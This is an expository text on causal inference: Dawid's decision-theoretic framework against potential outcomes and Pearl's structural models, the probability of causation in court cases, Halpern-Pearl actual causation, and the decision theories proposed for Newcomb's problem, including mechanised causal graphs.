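Dawid's usual example is a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. She needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last if she takes the aspirin, and another for if she doesn't. She picks the act with the smaller expected loss. Dawid calls these distributions hypothetical, because both acts are still open to her. A counterfactual contradicts something already known, as when she took the aspirin an hour ago and wonders whether the headache would have gone without it.

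The most popular rival approach uses potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin popularised in the 1970s. Each headache has two potential outcomes, its duration with aspirin ($Y_1$) and its duration without aspirin ($Y_0$). Both are assumed to exist before the patient chooses whether to take aspirin, and her choice determines which one becomes the actual duration. The pair has the same content as a mapping variable from aspirin to headache. Nobody can observe both outcomes, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference.

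Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, points out that no data can reveal the correlation between $Y_0$ and $Y_1$. In this invented example, headaches last 60 minutes on average without aspirin and 40 with it. Both durations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

| Correlation of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ | Effect of the aspirin | Headaches it prolongs |
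|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 20 minutes shorter for everyone | none |
| 0 | 20 minutes shorter on average, standard deviation 14 | 8% |
| −1 | 20 minutes shorter on average, standard deviation 20 | 16% |

A trial would produce the same kind of data in all three cases. If the person's loss depends only on how long her headache lasts, her best choice is also the same in all three. Dawid concludes that she needs only the two distributions, not the pair.

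### The regime indicator

Much of the available data comes from people who chose their own treatment. To connect such data with a decision, Dawid uses a regime indicator, a node without a probability that shows how a variable got its value. For a treatment $T$, the indicator $F_T$ has three values:

- $F_T = 1$: somebody intervenes and gives the patient the drug.
- $F_T = 0$: somebody intervenes and withholds it.
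- $F_T = \varnothing$, or "idle": nobody intervenes, and doctors and patients choose as usual.

So $T$ records which treatment the patient got, and $F_T$ records how she came to get it.

Extended conditional independence allows such an indicator to appear in a statement about independence. The statement $Y \perp\!\!\!\perp F_T \mid T$, read as "$Y$ is independent of $F_T$ given $T$", means that

$$P(y \mid T = t, F_T = \varnothing) = P(y \mid T = t, F_T = t)$$

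for each treatment $t$. The variable to the left of the sign must be an ordinary random variable, but those to the right need not be. With that restriction, the usual rules for conditional independence carry over almost unchanged, and one can read such statements from a graph by d-separation or the moral graph.

This condition is called ignorability. The left side of the equation is the recovery rate among patients who happened to get treatment $t$, which anyone can estimate from records. The right side is the rate that a decision maker needs. If ignorability holds, she can use the first rate in place of the second.

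In the hospital whose doctors give a drug mostly to the severely ill, ignorability fails, because 58 percent of the patients who get the drug recover, while 70 percent would recover if everyone got it. But two weaker conditions hold: severity is independent of $F_T$, and recovery is independent of $F_T$ given severity and treatment. Therefore

$$P(r \mid F_T = 1) = \sum_s P(s \mid F_T = 1)\,P(r \mid s, T = 1, F_T = 1) = \sum_s P(s \mid F_T = \varnothing)\,P(r \mid s, T = 1, F_T = \varnothing).$$

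The last expression contains only quantities from the records and again gives 0.70. It is Pearl's back-door formula, derived without the $do$-operator or any counterfactual.

To help people judge whether ignorability holds, Dawid distinguishes the treatment a patient receives from the one she would have received if nobody had intervened. Suppose the hospital gives everyone the drug. Of the patients whose doctors would have prescribed it anyway, 58 percent recover, compared with 82 percent of the others. The doctors' intentions are evidence about severity, so they still predict recovery even when everyone gets the same treatment. If doctors had prescribed at random, their intentions would not predict recovery, and ignorability would hold.

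### Which arrows gain a causal meaning

Dawid adds a regime indicator, $F$, to three graphs that are Markov equivalent without it. Three variables from the sneezing network can replace the abstract labels in his graphs. $F$ then indicates whether a doctor has triggered an allergic attack with an injection, prevented one with a pill, or done nothing.

| Graph | Effect of triggering or preventing an attack |
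|---|---|
| $F$ → Cat allergy → Cat → Scratched furniture | changes the probabilities of a cat and of scratches |
| $F$ → Cat allergy ← Cat ← Scratched furniture | leaves both probabilities unchanged |
| $F$ → Cat allergy ← Cat → Scratched furniture | leaves both probabilities unchanged |

In the sneezing network, only people near a cat have attacks, so the top graph implies that injecting the visitor would put a cat in the house. Without $F$, no data could count against that graph. With $F$, the top graph has different unmarried parents from the other two graphs, and the direction of the arrow between Cat allergy and Cat gains a causal meaning.

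The arrow between Cat and Scratched furniture still has no causal meaning. The lower two graphs remain Markov equivalent even with $F$, because neither represents what would happen if somebody brought in a cat. Giving that arrow a causal meaning requires an indicator for Cat as well. If every variable has its own indicator, no arrow can be reversed without changing the independences, so every arrow has causal meaning. Dawid regards Pearl's causal graphs as graphs of this kind with the indicators left out. He warns against adding indicators everywhere by habit, since each one requires strong assumptions about what stays the same under an intervention.

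Some arrows don't need a causal reading. Suppose a doctor's preference for a drug affects which patients get it. A researcher who can't measure this preference uses the doctor's prescription for the previous patient as an instrument. The previous prescription and this patient's treatment are associated because both reflect the doctor's preference, not because one caused the other. An arrow from the previous prescription to the treatment still represents the right independences, and the analysis works.

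Dawid uses "reification" for treating such an arrow as a feature of the world, which he compares to confusing a map with the territory. He thinks this mistake underlies much of causal discovery. That is a little harsh, since Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines openly assumed the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. Dawid objects that such conditions use terms like "direct cause", which hardly anyone has defined without referring to the graph, so nobody can check whether the graph is right. He had already argued in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010) for separating formal causal language from intuitive causal assumptions.

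Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replied that one can't place an indicator correctly without already knowing what causes what. He illustrated this with a graph whose arrows can be reversed without changing its independences. The same problem arises with only a treatment $T$ and an outcome $Y$, because the graphs $T \to Y$ and $T \leftarrow Y$ fit the same data. With $F_T$ added, the first implies ignorability, and the second implies that treatment has no effect on the outcome. Pearl thinks people store the knowledge needed to choose between them as arrows, meaning "who listens to whom", and not as lists of independences. He can tell at a glance that roosters don't cause sunrise, but when he examines a list of four independence statements, he is never sure whether he has left something out. Pearl used intervention variables himself in 1993 but soon dropped them as redundant. He also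 wants to be able to say that the moon causes tides without imagining that someone moves the moon.

Dawid (2022) responded in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that he includes the indicators from the start, because they express his causal assumptions, and never adds them to a graph of mere independences. He also finds "listening" an obscure metaphor. For causes that nobody can manipulate, he suggests letting the indicator stand for different cities or hospitals and looking for relations that stay the same in all of them. A clinical test, for example, may have the same error rates wherever doctors use it.

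On the effects of actions, Dawid and Pearl disagree mostly about what to draw in the diagrams. Both need causal assumptions that the observational data can't supply. They disagree more seriously about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if the facts had been different.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Shpitser and Pearl (2008) say in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that questions about seeing, doing and imagining form three levels, each requiring more detailed information than the one below. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) describe a drug for which the three levels give very different answers.

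A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Doctors can't observe resistance, but 95 percent of resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do. Doctors give the drug to 90 percent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 percent of those without.

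| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of treated patients survive, and what share of untreated ones? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | What share would survive if everyone got the drug, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

Under the doctors' own policy, 44 percent of patients survive, more than if everyone or no one got the drug. The last row of the table shows that the doctors also missed very few patients whom the drug would have saved. Someone who looked only at the survival rates would recommend the drug for everyone, with disastrous results, while someone who looked only at a trial of the drug would mistakenly ban it.

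The 2 percent comes from the full structural causal model, which nobody would have in practice, but the records and a trial can still narrow down the answer. In the trial, 25 percent of patients survive with the drug. According to the records, 21.5 percent of all patients got the drug and survived, so at most 3.5 percent went untreated but would have survived with it. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3 percent of all patients, so the drug would have saved between 0 and 7 percent of them.

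### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states roughly that, for almost any structural causal model, complete observational data do not determine the answers to all questions about interventions, and complete data from interventions do not determine the answers to all counterfactual questions.

Two models agree at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. The theorem states that the models with any collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

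The proof constructs rival models. To show that observations don't determine the effects of interventions, one takes a model in which some variables depend on each other and replaces it with one in which a single hidden variable determines all the observed ones. The joint distribution is the same, but no observed variable affects another. (If the variables were all independent to begin with, one instead adds an effect that doesn't show up in the observations.) To show that experiments don't determine counterfactuals, one changes how a few individuals would respond without changing the result of any experiment.

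Two models can fit the same trial data and still imply opposite counterfactuals. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial survive, as do half of those who don't take it. In one model, the drug has no effect on anyone. In another, it saves every patient who would have died without it and kills every patient who would have survived. If a patient took the drug and died, the probability that she would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

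In some deterministic systems, experiments are enough to settle counterfactuals. If a lamp is lit exactly when its switch is on, experiments with the switch are consistent with only one model, and that model implies that on any particular evening the lamp would have been dark with the switch off. Such cases may have "probability zero", but that doesn't make them rare among systems people design, because people build devices like switches deliberately. The same is true of the violations of faithfulness to which Meek's theorem assigns probability zero.

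The theorem also covers only inferences from data without assumptions about the graph. The hospital's records determine the effect of its drug once one assumes that severity is the only confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their result doesn't make causal inference impossible. The theorem makes precise Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

### The probability of causation

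Courts often have to ask the third kind of question. Suppose that in a randomised trial, 30 percent of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, and 12 percent of those not exposed. One of the exposed patients falls ill and sues the manufacturer. Dawid defines the probability of causation as the probability that she would have stayed well without the exposure, given that she was exposed and fell ill:

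$$PC = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1, Y_1 = 1),$$

where $X = 1$ means that she was exposed, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ equal 1 if she would fall ill with and without exposure. Bareinboim and colleagues call the same quantity the probability of necessity.

People are of four kinds, according to whether they would fall ill if exposed and whether they would if not exposed. The trial determines only two sums. Those who fall ill either way and those who fall ill only if exposed together make up 0.30 of the population. Those who fall ill either way and those who fall ill only if not exposed together make up 0.12. Two structural causal models fit these sums equally well. In both, $\varepsilon$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an exposed person falls ill if $\varepsilon < 0.30$. An unexposed person falls ill if $\varepsilon < 0.12$ in model A and if $\varepsilon > 0.88$ in model B.

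| Kind of person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill either way | 0.12 | 0 |
| Ill only if exposed | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Ill only if not exposed | 0 | 0.12 |
| Well either way | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Probability of causation | 0.18/0.30 = 60% | 0.30/0.30 = 100% |

Every model that fits the trial gives a value within this range. At most 0.12 of the population fall ill either way, so at least $0.30 - 0.12 = 0.18$ fall ill only if exposed. A larger trial would estimate the two rates more accurately but would not narrow the range.

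A range for the probability of causation can be enough to decide a case. If the court's standard is "more likely than not", a range that starts at 60 percent meets it. In general, the lower end is $1 - p_0/p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the risks with and without exposure, so it exceeds one half whenever exposure more than doubles the risk. A smaller increase doesn't by itself mean that the claimant should lose, because the probability of causation may still exceed one half. With risks of 20 and 12 percent, it is anywhere between 40 and 100 percent.

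Dawid notes that data on further variables can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose half the participants carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 50 percent fall ill with exposure and 4 percent without. Among the rest, 10 percent fall ill with exposure and 20 percent without. The overall rates are still 30 and 12 percent, but at least 46 percent of carriers, or 23 percent of all participants, fall ill only if exposed. The probability of causation is therefore at least $0.23/0.30 \approx 77$ percent, even for a patient who hasn't been tested for the gene. For a carrier it is at least 92 percent, while for a non-carrier it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

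The data rarely determine a single value. They do if nobody falls ill without exposure, since the exposure must then have caused every case. Assuming that the chemical never protects anyone also gives a single value, 60 percent. The overall rates are compatible with that assumption but can't confirm it, and the results for people without the gene would refute it. All these figures also assume that the claimant resembles the people in the trial, which may not be true if she chose to expose herself.

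### Are counterfactuals worth the trouble?

Pearl argued in *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010) that structural equations provide a coherent mathematical foundation for counterfactuals. In 2022 he objected that Dawid's framework excludes the whole third level of the causal hierarchy, the counterfactual level, and so can't express the probability of causation, personalised decisions, or much of the analysis of how a cause acts through intermediate steps.

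Dawid accepts that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable for finding the cause of a particular outcome. But he rejects the single answer that a structural causal model gives to a counterfactual question, because that answer depends on a choice between models that no data could justify. He also asks why only the disturbances should stay the same in the imagined world as in the real one.

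So both can accept the range from 60 to 100 percent, but they disagree about whether anything justifies a narrower one. A toxicologist who understands how a chemical acts on the body may have good reason to believe that the chemical never protects anyone. This knowledge comes from other experiments and general theory, not from the trial, and a structural causal model is a convenient way to use it. Dawid's warning applies when a modeller picks the functions for convenience and then reports 60 percent as a finding.

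Potential outcomes need not involve such choices. Richardson and Robins, who use them, had long shared some of Dawid's doubts about structural causal models. In particular, the usual assumption that the disturbances are independent is untestable, and it lets one calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could measure. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, compared Dawid's theory with their own single-world intervention graphs. One makes such a graph by splitting the node for the treatment in two. In the hospital example:

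1. One half keeps the arrow from Severity. It represents the treatment the doctor would have chosen.
2. The other half keeps the arrow to Recovery. It has the fixed value $t$ that the hospital imposes.
3. Recovery becomes the potential outcome Recovery($t$).

The only path from the doctor's choice to Recovery($t$) now goes through Severity, so the two are independent given severity, which justifies adjusting for it. The graph is "single-world" because it never contains Recovery(1) and Recovery(0) together. It therefore requires no assumption about how they are correlated.

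To connect the graph with the records, Richardson and Robins assume that an intervention makes no difference to patients who would have got the same treatment anyway. In an example with 1,000 patients, 500 ordinarily get the drug and 290 of them recover. If the hospital gives the drug to everyone, 290 of those 500 still recover, as do 410 of the other 500. Richardson and Robins prove that, with assumptions like this one, a slightly reformulated version of Dawid's theory has exactly the same structure as theirs.

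They also object to regime indicators. Suppose the hospital's way of giving everyone the drug overworks the nurses and lowers the recovery rate from 0.70 to 0.58, while its way of withholding the drug includes extra care, which raises the rate from 0.60 to 0.72. These happen to be the rates in the records, so recovery is independent of $F_T$ given $T$, and the drug looks harmful when it actually helps. Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answers that the rates would be right for a patient who faced just those interventions. His answer is consistent, but it makes an indicator only as informative as the description of the interventions it stands for.

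Dawid otherwise accepts that the theories match closely, but he corrects several steps in the argument. He takes the match as confirmation that potential outcomes are "totally inessential" for predicting the effects of actions, although they "seem unavoidable" for true counterfactuals.

### Two stone-throwers

Even a complete structural causal model can't show what caused a particular event without a definition of "cause". The probability of causation uses the simplest test, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under this test, the exposure caused the illness if the patient would have stayed well without it.

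The but-for test gives the wrong answer in a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw therefore didn't cause the bottle to break, but clearly it did.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. In a simpler version that Halpern proposed in 2015, $X = x$ is a cause of an event if three conditions hold:

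1. $X$ had the value $x$, and the event happened.
2. One can choose a different value for $X$, and a set of other variables to hold fixed at the values they actually had, such that the event would not have happened.
3. If $X$ consists of several variables, no smaller group of them meets the second condition.

Applying this to the bottle requires variables for the throws, for whether each stone hits, and for whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's stone hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either stone hits. If one holds fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit and imagines that Suzy doesn't throw, neither stone hits and the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables one holds fixed, Suzy's stone still hits without his throw and the bottle shatters.

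The earliest version of the definition, from 2001, let one hold other variables at values they didn't have, which led to absurd results. Mark Hopkins and Pearl imagined a prisoner who dies if $A$ loads a gun and $B$ fires it, or if $C$ shoots him with another gun. $A$ loads the gun, $B$ doesn't fire, and $C$ shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counted $A$'s loading as a cause of the death, because loading the gun would have mattered if $B$ had fired and $C$ hadn't. The 2015 version only lets one hold $B$ at "didn't fire", so $A$'s loading is not a cause.

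The definition requires several things that a Bayesian network may lack. The network must include the right variables. If it contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy have identical roles, and nothing in it can single out her throw. One must also know what actually happened, including which stone hit. Where chance is involved, one also needs the functions behind the probability tables. Models A and B have the same tables, but suppose the claimant's disturbance is $\varepsilon = 0.05$. In model A she would have fallen ill without the exposure, so it isn't a cause of her illness, whereas in model B she would have stayed well without it, so it is a cause.

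In a more detailed model, the exposure might resemble Suzy's stone, making the claimant ill just before some other cause would have. The but-for test misses such cases, so the probability that the exposure caused her illness could be higher than the 60 percent the test implies. It can't be lower, because anything that passes the but-for test also satisfies Halpern and Pearl's definition.

Even the functions may not be enough to match ordinary judgments. Suppose a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, but it would have lived if the gardener or any of the neighbours had watered it. The equations treat all these people alike, so the definition makes each neighbour's failure a cause of the plant's death, although most people would blame only the gardener. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later added a ranking of how normal situations are, so that the gardener's lapse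 counts as more of a cause than a neighbour's inaction. This ranking depends on what people expect of gardeners and neighbours, which has to be added to the model separately.

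## Newcomb's problem and choices that are predicted, 1994–2026

An influence diagram gives a decision node no probability and no causes. The arrows into it show only what the decision maker knows. This is harmless as long as her choice tells her nothing new about the world. But choices have causes, such as a person's character and upbringing, and someone who knows them may be able to predict what she will do. Her choice is then evidence about its causes and about anything else they affect.

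The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb thought up in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one containing \$1,000 and an opaque one containing either \$1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she came in, a predictor with a good record examined her and predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

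Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Wolpert and Benford (2018) write in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box, because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

### Conditioning on an act and intervening on it

Newcomb's problem doesn't fit an ordinary influence diagram. An arrow from Choice to Prediction would make the prediction an effect of a choice that comes later. An arrow from Prediction to Choice would be an information arc, meaning that the agent knows the prediction when choosing. With no arrow between them, the diagram implies that the prediction is unrelated to the choice.

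One can draw the problem as a causal Bayesian network if Choice becomes a chance node with its own causes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a node for the person's disposition, with arrows into Prediction and Choice, which both have arrows into Payoff. Suppose half of all people are disposed to take one box and half to take both, everyone acts on their disposition, and the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99 percent of the time.

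Under evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, a person evaluates each choice $d$ by conditioning on it and computing $E[U \mid D = d]$. If the predictor's accuracy is $R$, the expected value is $1{,}000{,}000R$ dollars for taking one box and $1{,}000{,}000(1 - R) + 1{,}000$ dollars for taking both. Taking one box is better whenever $R$ exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly above chance.

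In causal decision theory, a person evaluates an act by intervening on it, which means computing $E[U \mid do(D = d)]$. The intervention removes the arrow from Disposition to Choice, so the choice is no longer evidence about the prediction. If the million is in the box with probability $q$, taking one box has an expected value of $\$1{,}000{,}000q$, and taking both is worth \$1,000 more, whatever $q$ is.

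| | Chance of the million with one box | Chance of the million with both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.99 | 0.01 | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| Intervening | 0.5 | 0.5 | \$500,000 | \$501,000 |

The same disagreement is the source of the two requirements for states in Savage's scheme. "The million is in the box" can be a state if states only have to be beyond the person's causal influence, as Joyce requires, but not if they have to be probabilistically independent of the acts. If it is a state, taking both boxes is better by \$1,000 in each column of the table.

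People who take one box usually leave rich and people who take both usually don't, which one-boxers regard as a strong argument for taking one. Joyce, whose reply appears in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, grants that learning one had taken a single box would be good news. But he thinks a choice should depend on what the act brings about, not on the news it carries.

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, gives a case in which conditioning looks much worse. Suppose, contrary to fact, that cats can't infect anyone with the parasite *Toxoplasma*, but that people who already have it tend to like cats and sometimes fall ill. In this adapted version, spending time with cats is worth 1 and falling ill is worth $-100$. Five percent of people who spend time with cats fall ill, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Conditioning gives $1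 - 5 = -4$ for spending time with cats and $-2$ for avoiding them, so an evidential decision theorist would seem to have to avoid cats, even though doing so protects nobody.

An evidential decision theorist can answer this with d-separation. If the parasite affects her choice only by making her feel drawn to cats, and she has already noticed whether she feels drawn to them, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the parasite. She should then enjoy the cats, whether she evaluates her options by conditioning or by intervening. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. It doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem as defined in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026). The paper stipulates that nothing the person knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, changes her probability that the prediction is right given what she does.

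### Is a choice an intervention?

In 1994 Meek and Glymour suggested that everyone in the dispute should maximise expected utility by conditioning, and that the two sides differ only about whether a choice is an ordinary event or an intervention. One can add the intervention to the graph as a node with an arrow into Choice and no connection to Disposition. Given an intervention to take both boxes, the million is as likely as it was before, so taking both is better. Pearl and Hitchcock later endorsed the idea. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds it attractive because it lets a person take both boxes without turning down the option she expects to leave her better off.

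Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* (2017) raises three difficulties, one of which is that there may be no intervention available. In the network above, every agent acts on her disposition and all the errors are the predictor's, so nothing independent of Disposition affects the choice. The agent still has a choice to make, as does a robot whose program determines its behaviour.

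Another difficulty is that an intervention in the technical sense may be nothing like a choice. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in people's muscles sometimes make them grab one box when they meant to take two. These fluctuations are independent of disposition, so they qualify as interventions, but nobody controls them. It would be odd to base a deliberate choice on what happens after an involuntary movement.

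The remaining difficulty is that two causally unconnected events can still be evidence about each other for someone who doesn't know their chances. In Stern's example, the forecasters Jim and Kim each state the chance of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai on the same day. Jim says 0.8 for both, Kim says 0.4 for both, and one of them is right about both. Someone who trusts them equally gives bad air a probability of 0.6. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, Jim becomes twice as likely as Kim to be right, and the probability of bad air rises to 0.67.

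Schwarz applies this to choices. Suppose a smoker is equally confident in two hypotheses. Under the first, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. Under the second, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent under each hypothesis, but conditioning on intervening to smoke raises her probability of cancer from 0.5 to 0.82, so she would give up smoking because of a correlation she knows is spurious.

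One remedy is to compute the expected utility of an act separately under each causal hypothesis $K$, and to average the results with weights that the act can't change:

$$EU(a) = \sum_K P(K) \sum_o P(o \mid do(a), K)\,u(o).$$

Schwarz points out that this makes the intervention unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the opaque box is full or that it is empty. Taking both boxes is better by \$1,000 under each hypothesis, even if one conditions on the act rather than intervening on it. The result is more or less the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s, with causal networks as the hypotheses.

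Stern instead keeps the intervention and adds a condition on what a real choice is. The person must be certain how likely she is to choose each option, so that her choice gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true. This solves the cases with forecasters but not those with foreknowledge. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a genetic condition affects one baby in ten and always causes low weight, that smoking causes it half the time, and that nothing else does. Given what the oracle said, the baby must have the condition if she doesn't smoke, but the probability is only $0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$ if she does. This is explaining away, and it happens even if smoking is an intervention, because low weight is a common effect of smoking and the condition.

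She can't improve her baby's genes by smoking. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, therefore proposes a new way of taking account of such foreknowledge, in which the mother treats the oracle's news as if somebody had set the baby's weight by intervention, which removes the arrows into it. To justify this, Stern needs the stronger condition that a person making a real choice is equally likely to take any of her options. This condition is demanding, since most people come to a decision already inclined one way. Stern accepts that rejecting it may be the start of a new argument against taking both boxes.

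### Decisions made before the prediction

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011 that even causal decision theorists should take one box. He held that the person has in effect decided before the predictor examines her, even if she has never thought about the question. Her deliberation only reveals a view she already had. In the graph, this earlier state has arrows into both the prediction and the act. If deciding means setting that state, then intervening on it changes the prediction too, and taking one box is worth \$990,000, compared with \$11,000 for taking both.

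Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. Suppose someone enters the building intending to take one box, the predictor notes this, and she changes her mind after an hour's thought. The graph then needs one node for her state when the predictor examined her and another for her state when she chooses. Only the earlier state has an arrow into the prediction, and she can no longer change that state by the time she deliberates. Spohn's graph is right for people whose deliberation can't change their minds, but those people have little need for advice.

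### One network or two

Wolpert and Benford think the problem is badly specified. In their account, each side assumes a different factorisation of the joint distribution of the choice $y$ and the prediction $g$. The one-boxer uses $P(y)\,P(g \mid y)$, where she controls $P(y)$ and the predictor's skill fixes $P(g \mid y)$. The two-boxer uses $P(y)\,P(g)$, where she controls her choice and the predictor independently controls the prediction.

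These assumptions can't both hold. If the choice and the prediction are independent, the probability that the prediction is right is $P(g = \text{one})$ when the person takes one box and $P(g = \text{both})$ when the person takes both. These add up to 1, but for a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time in each case they would have to add up to 1.98. The only exception is a person who is certain to make one particular choice, because the accuracy for the other choice is then undefined. The conflict occurs for almost any accuracy, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. They conclude that one has to specify which network applies, and that this determines the right choice.

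However, the network with a disposition can produce both answers by itself. In it, the prediction matches the choice 99 percent of the time among people who choose for themselves, but half the time if somebody sets the choice from outside. Neal objects that a network without the correlation leaves out the feature that defines the problem, since two-boxers accept the correlation and deny only that the choice causes the prediction.

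Wolpert and Benford also claim that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice, because their analysis has no time variable. This is hard to accept, because if the predictor fills the box after watching the player choose, the choice causes the box's contents, and a causal decision theorist will take one box. The factorisation $P(y)\,P(g \mid y)$ is the same in both cases, but the arrow from $y$ to $g$ describes a cause only when the choice comes first.

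### A node for the computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 adds a different kind of node to the graph. Altair illustrates it with two mechanical calculators, one built by Mayan engineers and the other by engineers in Song dynasty China. Each has to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Before either finishes, an observer who hasn't done the multiplication assigns a probability of one half to the third digit of each answer being even. If the Chinese calculator then shows an odd third digit, the Mayan one must show an odd third digit too, although neither device affects the other. A common cause of their construction wouldn't explain this, because once the observer knows that both devices multiply correctly, d-separation would make their answers independent.

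The missing node stands for the product itself, a mathematical fact she doesn't yet know, and has an arrow into each calculator's answer. In timeless decision theory, a person treats the output of her own decision procedure as such a fact and intervenes on the node for that output. If the predictor runs the same procedure, this node has arrows into both Prediction and Choice. The intervention then changes both, so she takes one box.

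The theory also recommends cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Causal decision theorists defect, because defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. The theory instead treats the choice as setting the output of the computation that both copies share, so each copy gets 3 if the output is to cooperate and 2 if it is to defect.

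A later version, functional decision theory, likewise asks how the person would like every instance of her decision procedure to behave. The main difficulty for both theories is explaining what it means to intervene on a mathematical fact. If one imagines that $758{,}439 \times 990{,}452$ has a different value, it is unclear which other facts of arithmetic should change with it. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that no one can yet say, even in principle, how to learn the effects of such interventions by observation or experiment.

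A copy of the same program should clearly get an arrow from the node. The case is less clear for a predictor that relies on a person's age and school grades. It doesn't run anything like her computation, but its predictions may still be right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

### Nodes for how each variable is determined

MacDermott and colleagues use a more general device, the mechanised graph, which needs no disposition node. Each variable in the graph has a second node, its mechanism, whose value fixes the variable's probability table. The mechanism of a decision is the person's decision rule, which says what she would do for each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has learned about this rule, so an arrow runs from the decision's mechanism to the prediction's mechanism.

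If a node $\tilde D$ represents the decision rule, the rival theories correspond to different operations on the same graph. Evidential decision theorists condition on the decision $D$. Causal decision theorists intervene on $D$, which removes the arrow from $\tilde D$ to $D$. Functional decision theorists intervene on $\tilde D$, which leaves the path from the rule to the prediction intact.

The difference between choosing an act and choosing a rule is clearest when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million there. If she sees it, her act gives no further evidence about the contents, because knowing the prediction blocks the path between them. Taking both boxes then has the higher expected payoff whether she conditions or intervenes on the act. But people who reason like this seldom see a million. If the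 predictor is 99 percent accurate, they average $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$ dollars. Those who would take one box on seeing the million, and both otherwise, average $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$ dollars.

To get the higher average, one has to evaluate decision rules without first taking the observation into account, which MacDermott and colleagues call being "updateless". They work out what this means for the different theories:

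| Method | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (evidential) | one box | both | cooperate |
| Intervene on the act (causal) | both | both | defect |
| Condition on the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Intervene on the rule, physically | one box | one box | defect |
| Intervene on the rule, logically (functional) | one box | one box | cooperate |

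The last two rows differ because a person and her copy run the same source code. Physically changing the rule in one of them leaves the other unchanged, while logically changing what the code computes changes both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the rule is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since it gives the same answers here without requiring a theory of logical causes. They think such cases matter more for AI systems than for people, because others can copy or inspect a program.

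Mechanised graphs also show why some versions of the problem make no sense. If the predictor had to predict her actual choice, a contrary person could take one box exactly when the million is missing, making every prediction about her wrong. The graph would need arrows in both directions between Prediction and Choice, forming a loop. Predicting how she would respond to a full box avoids this, because the prediction depends on her decision rule, which doesn't depend on the prediction.

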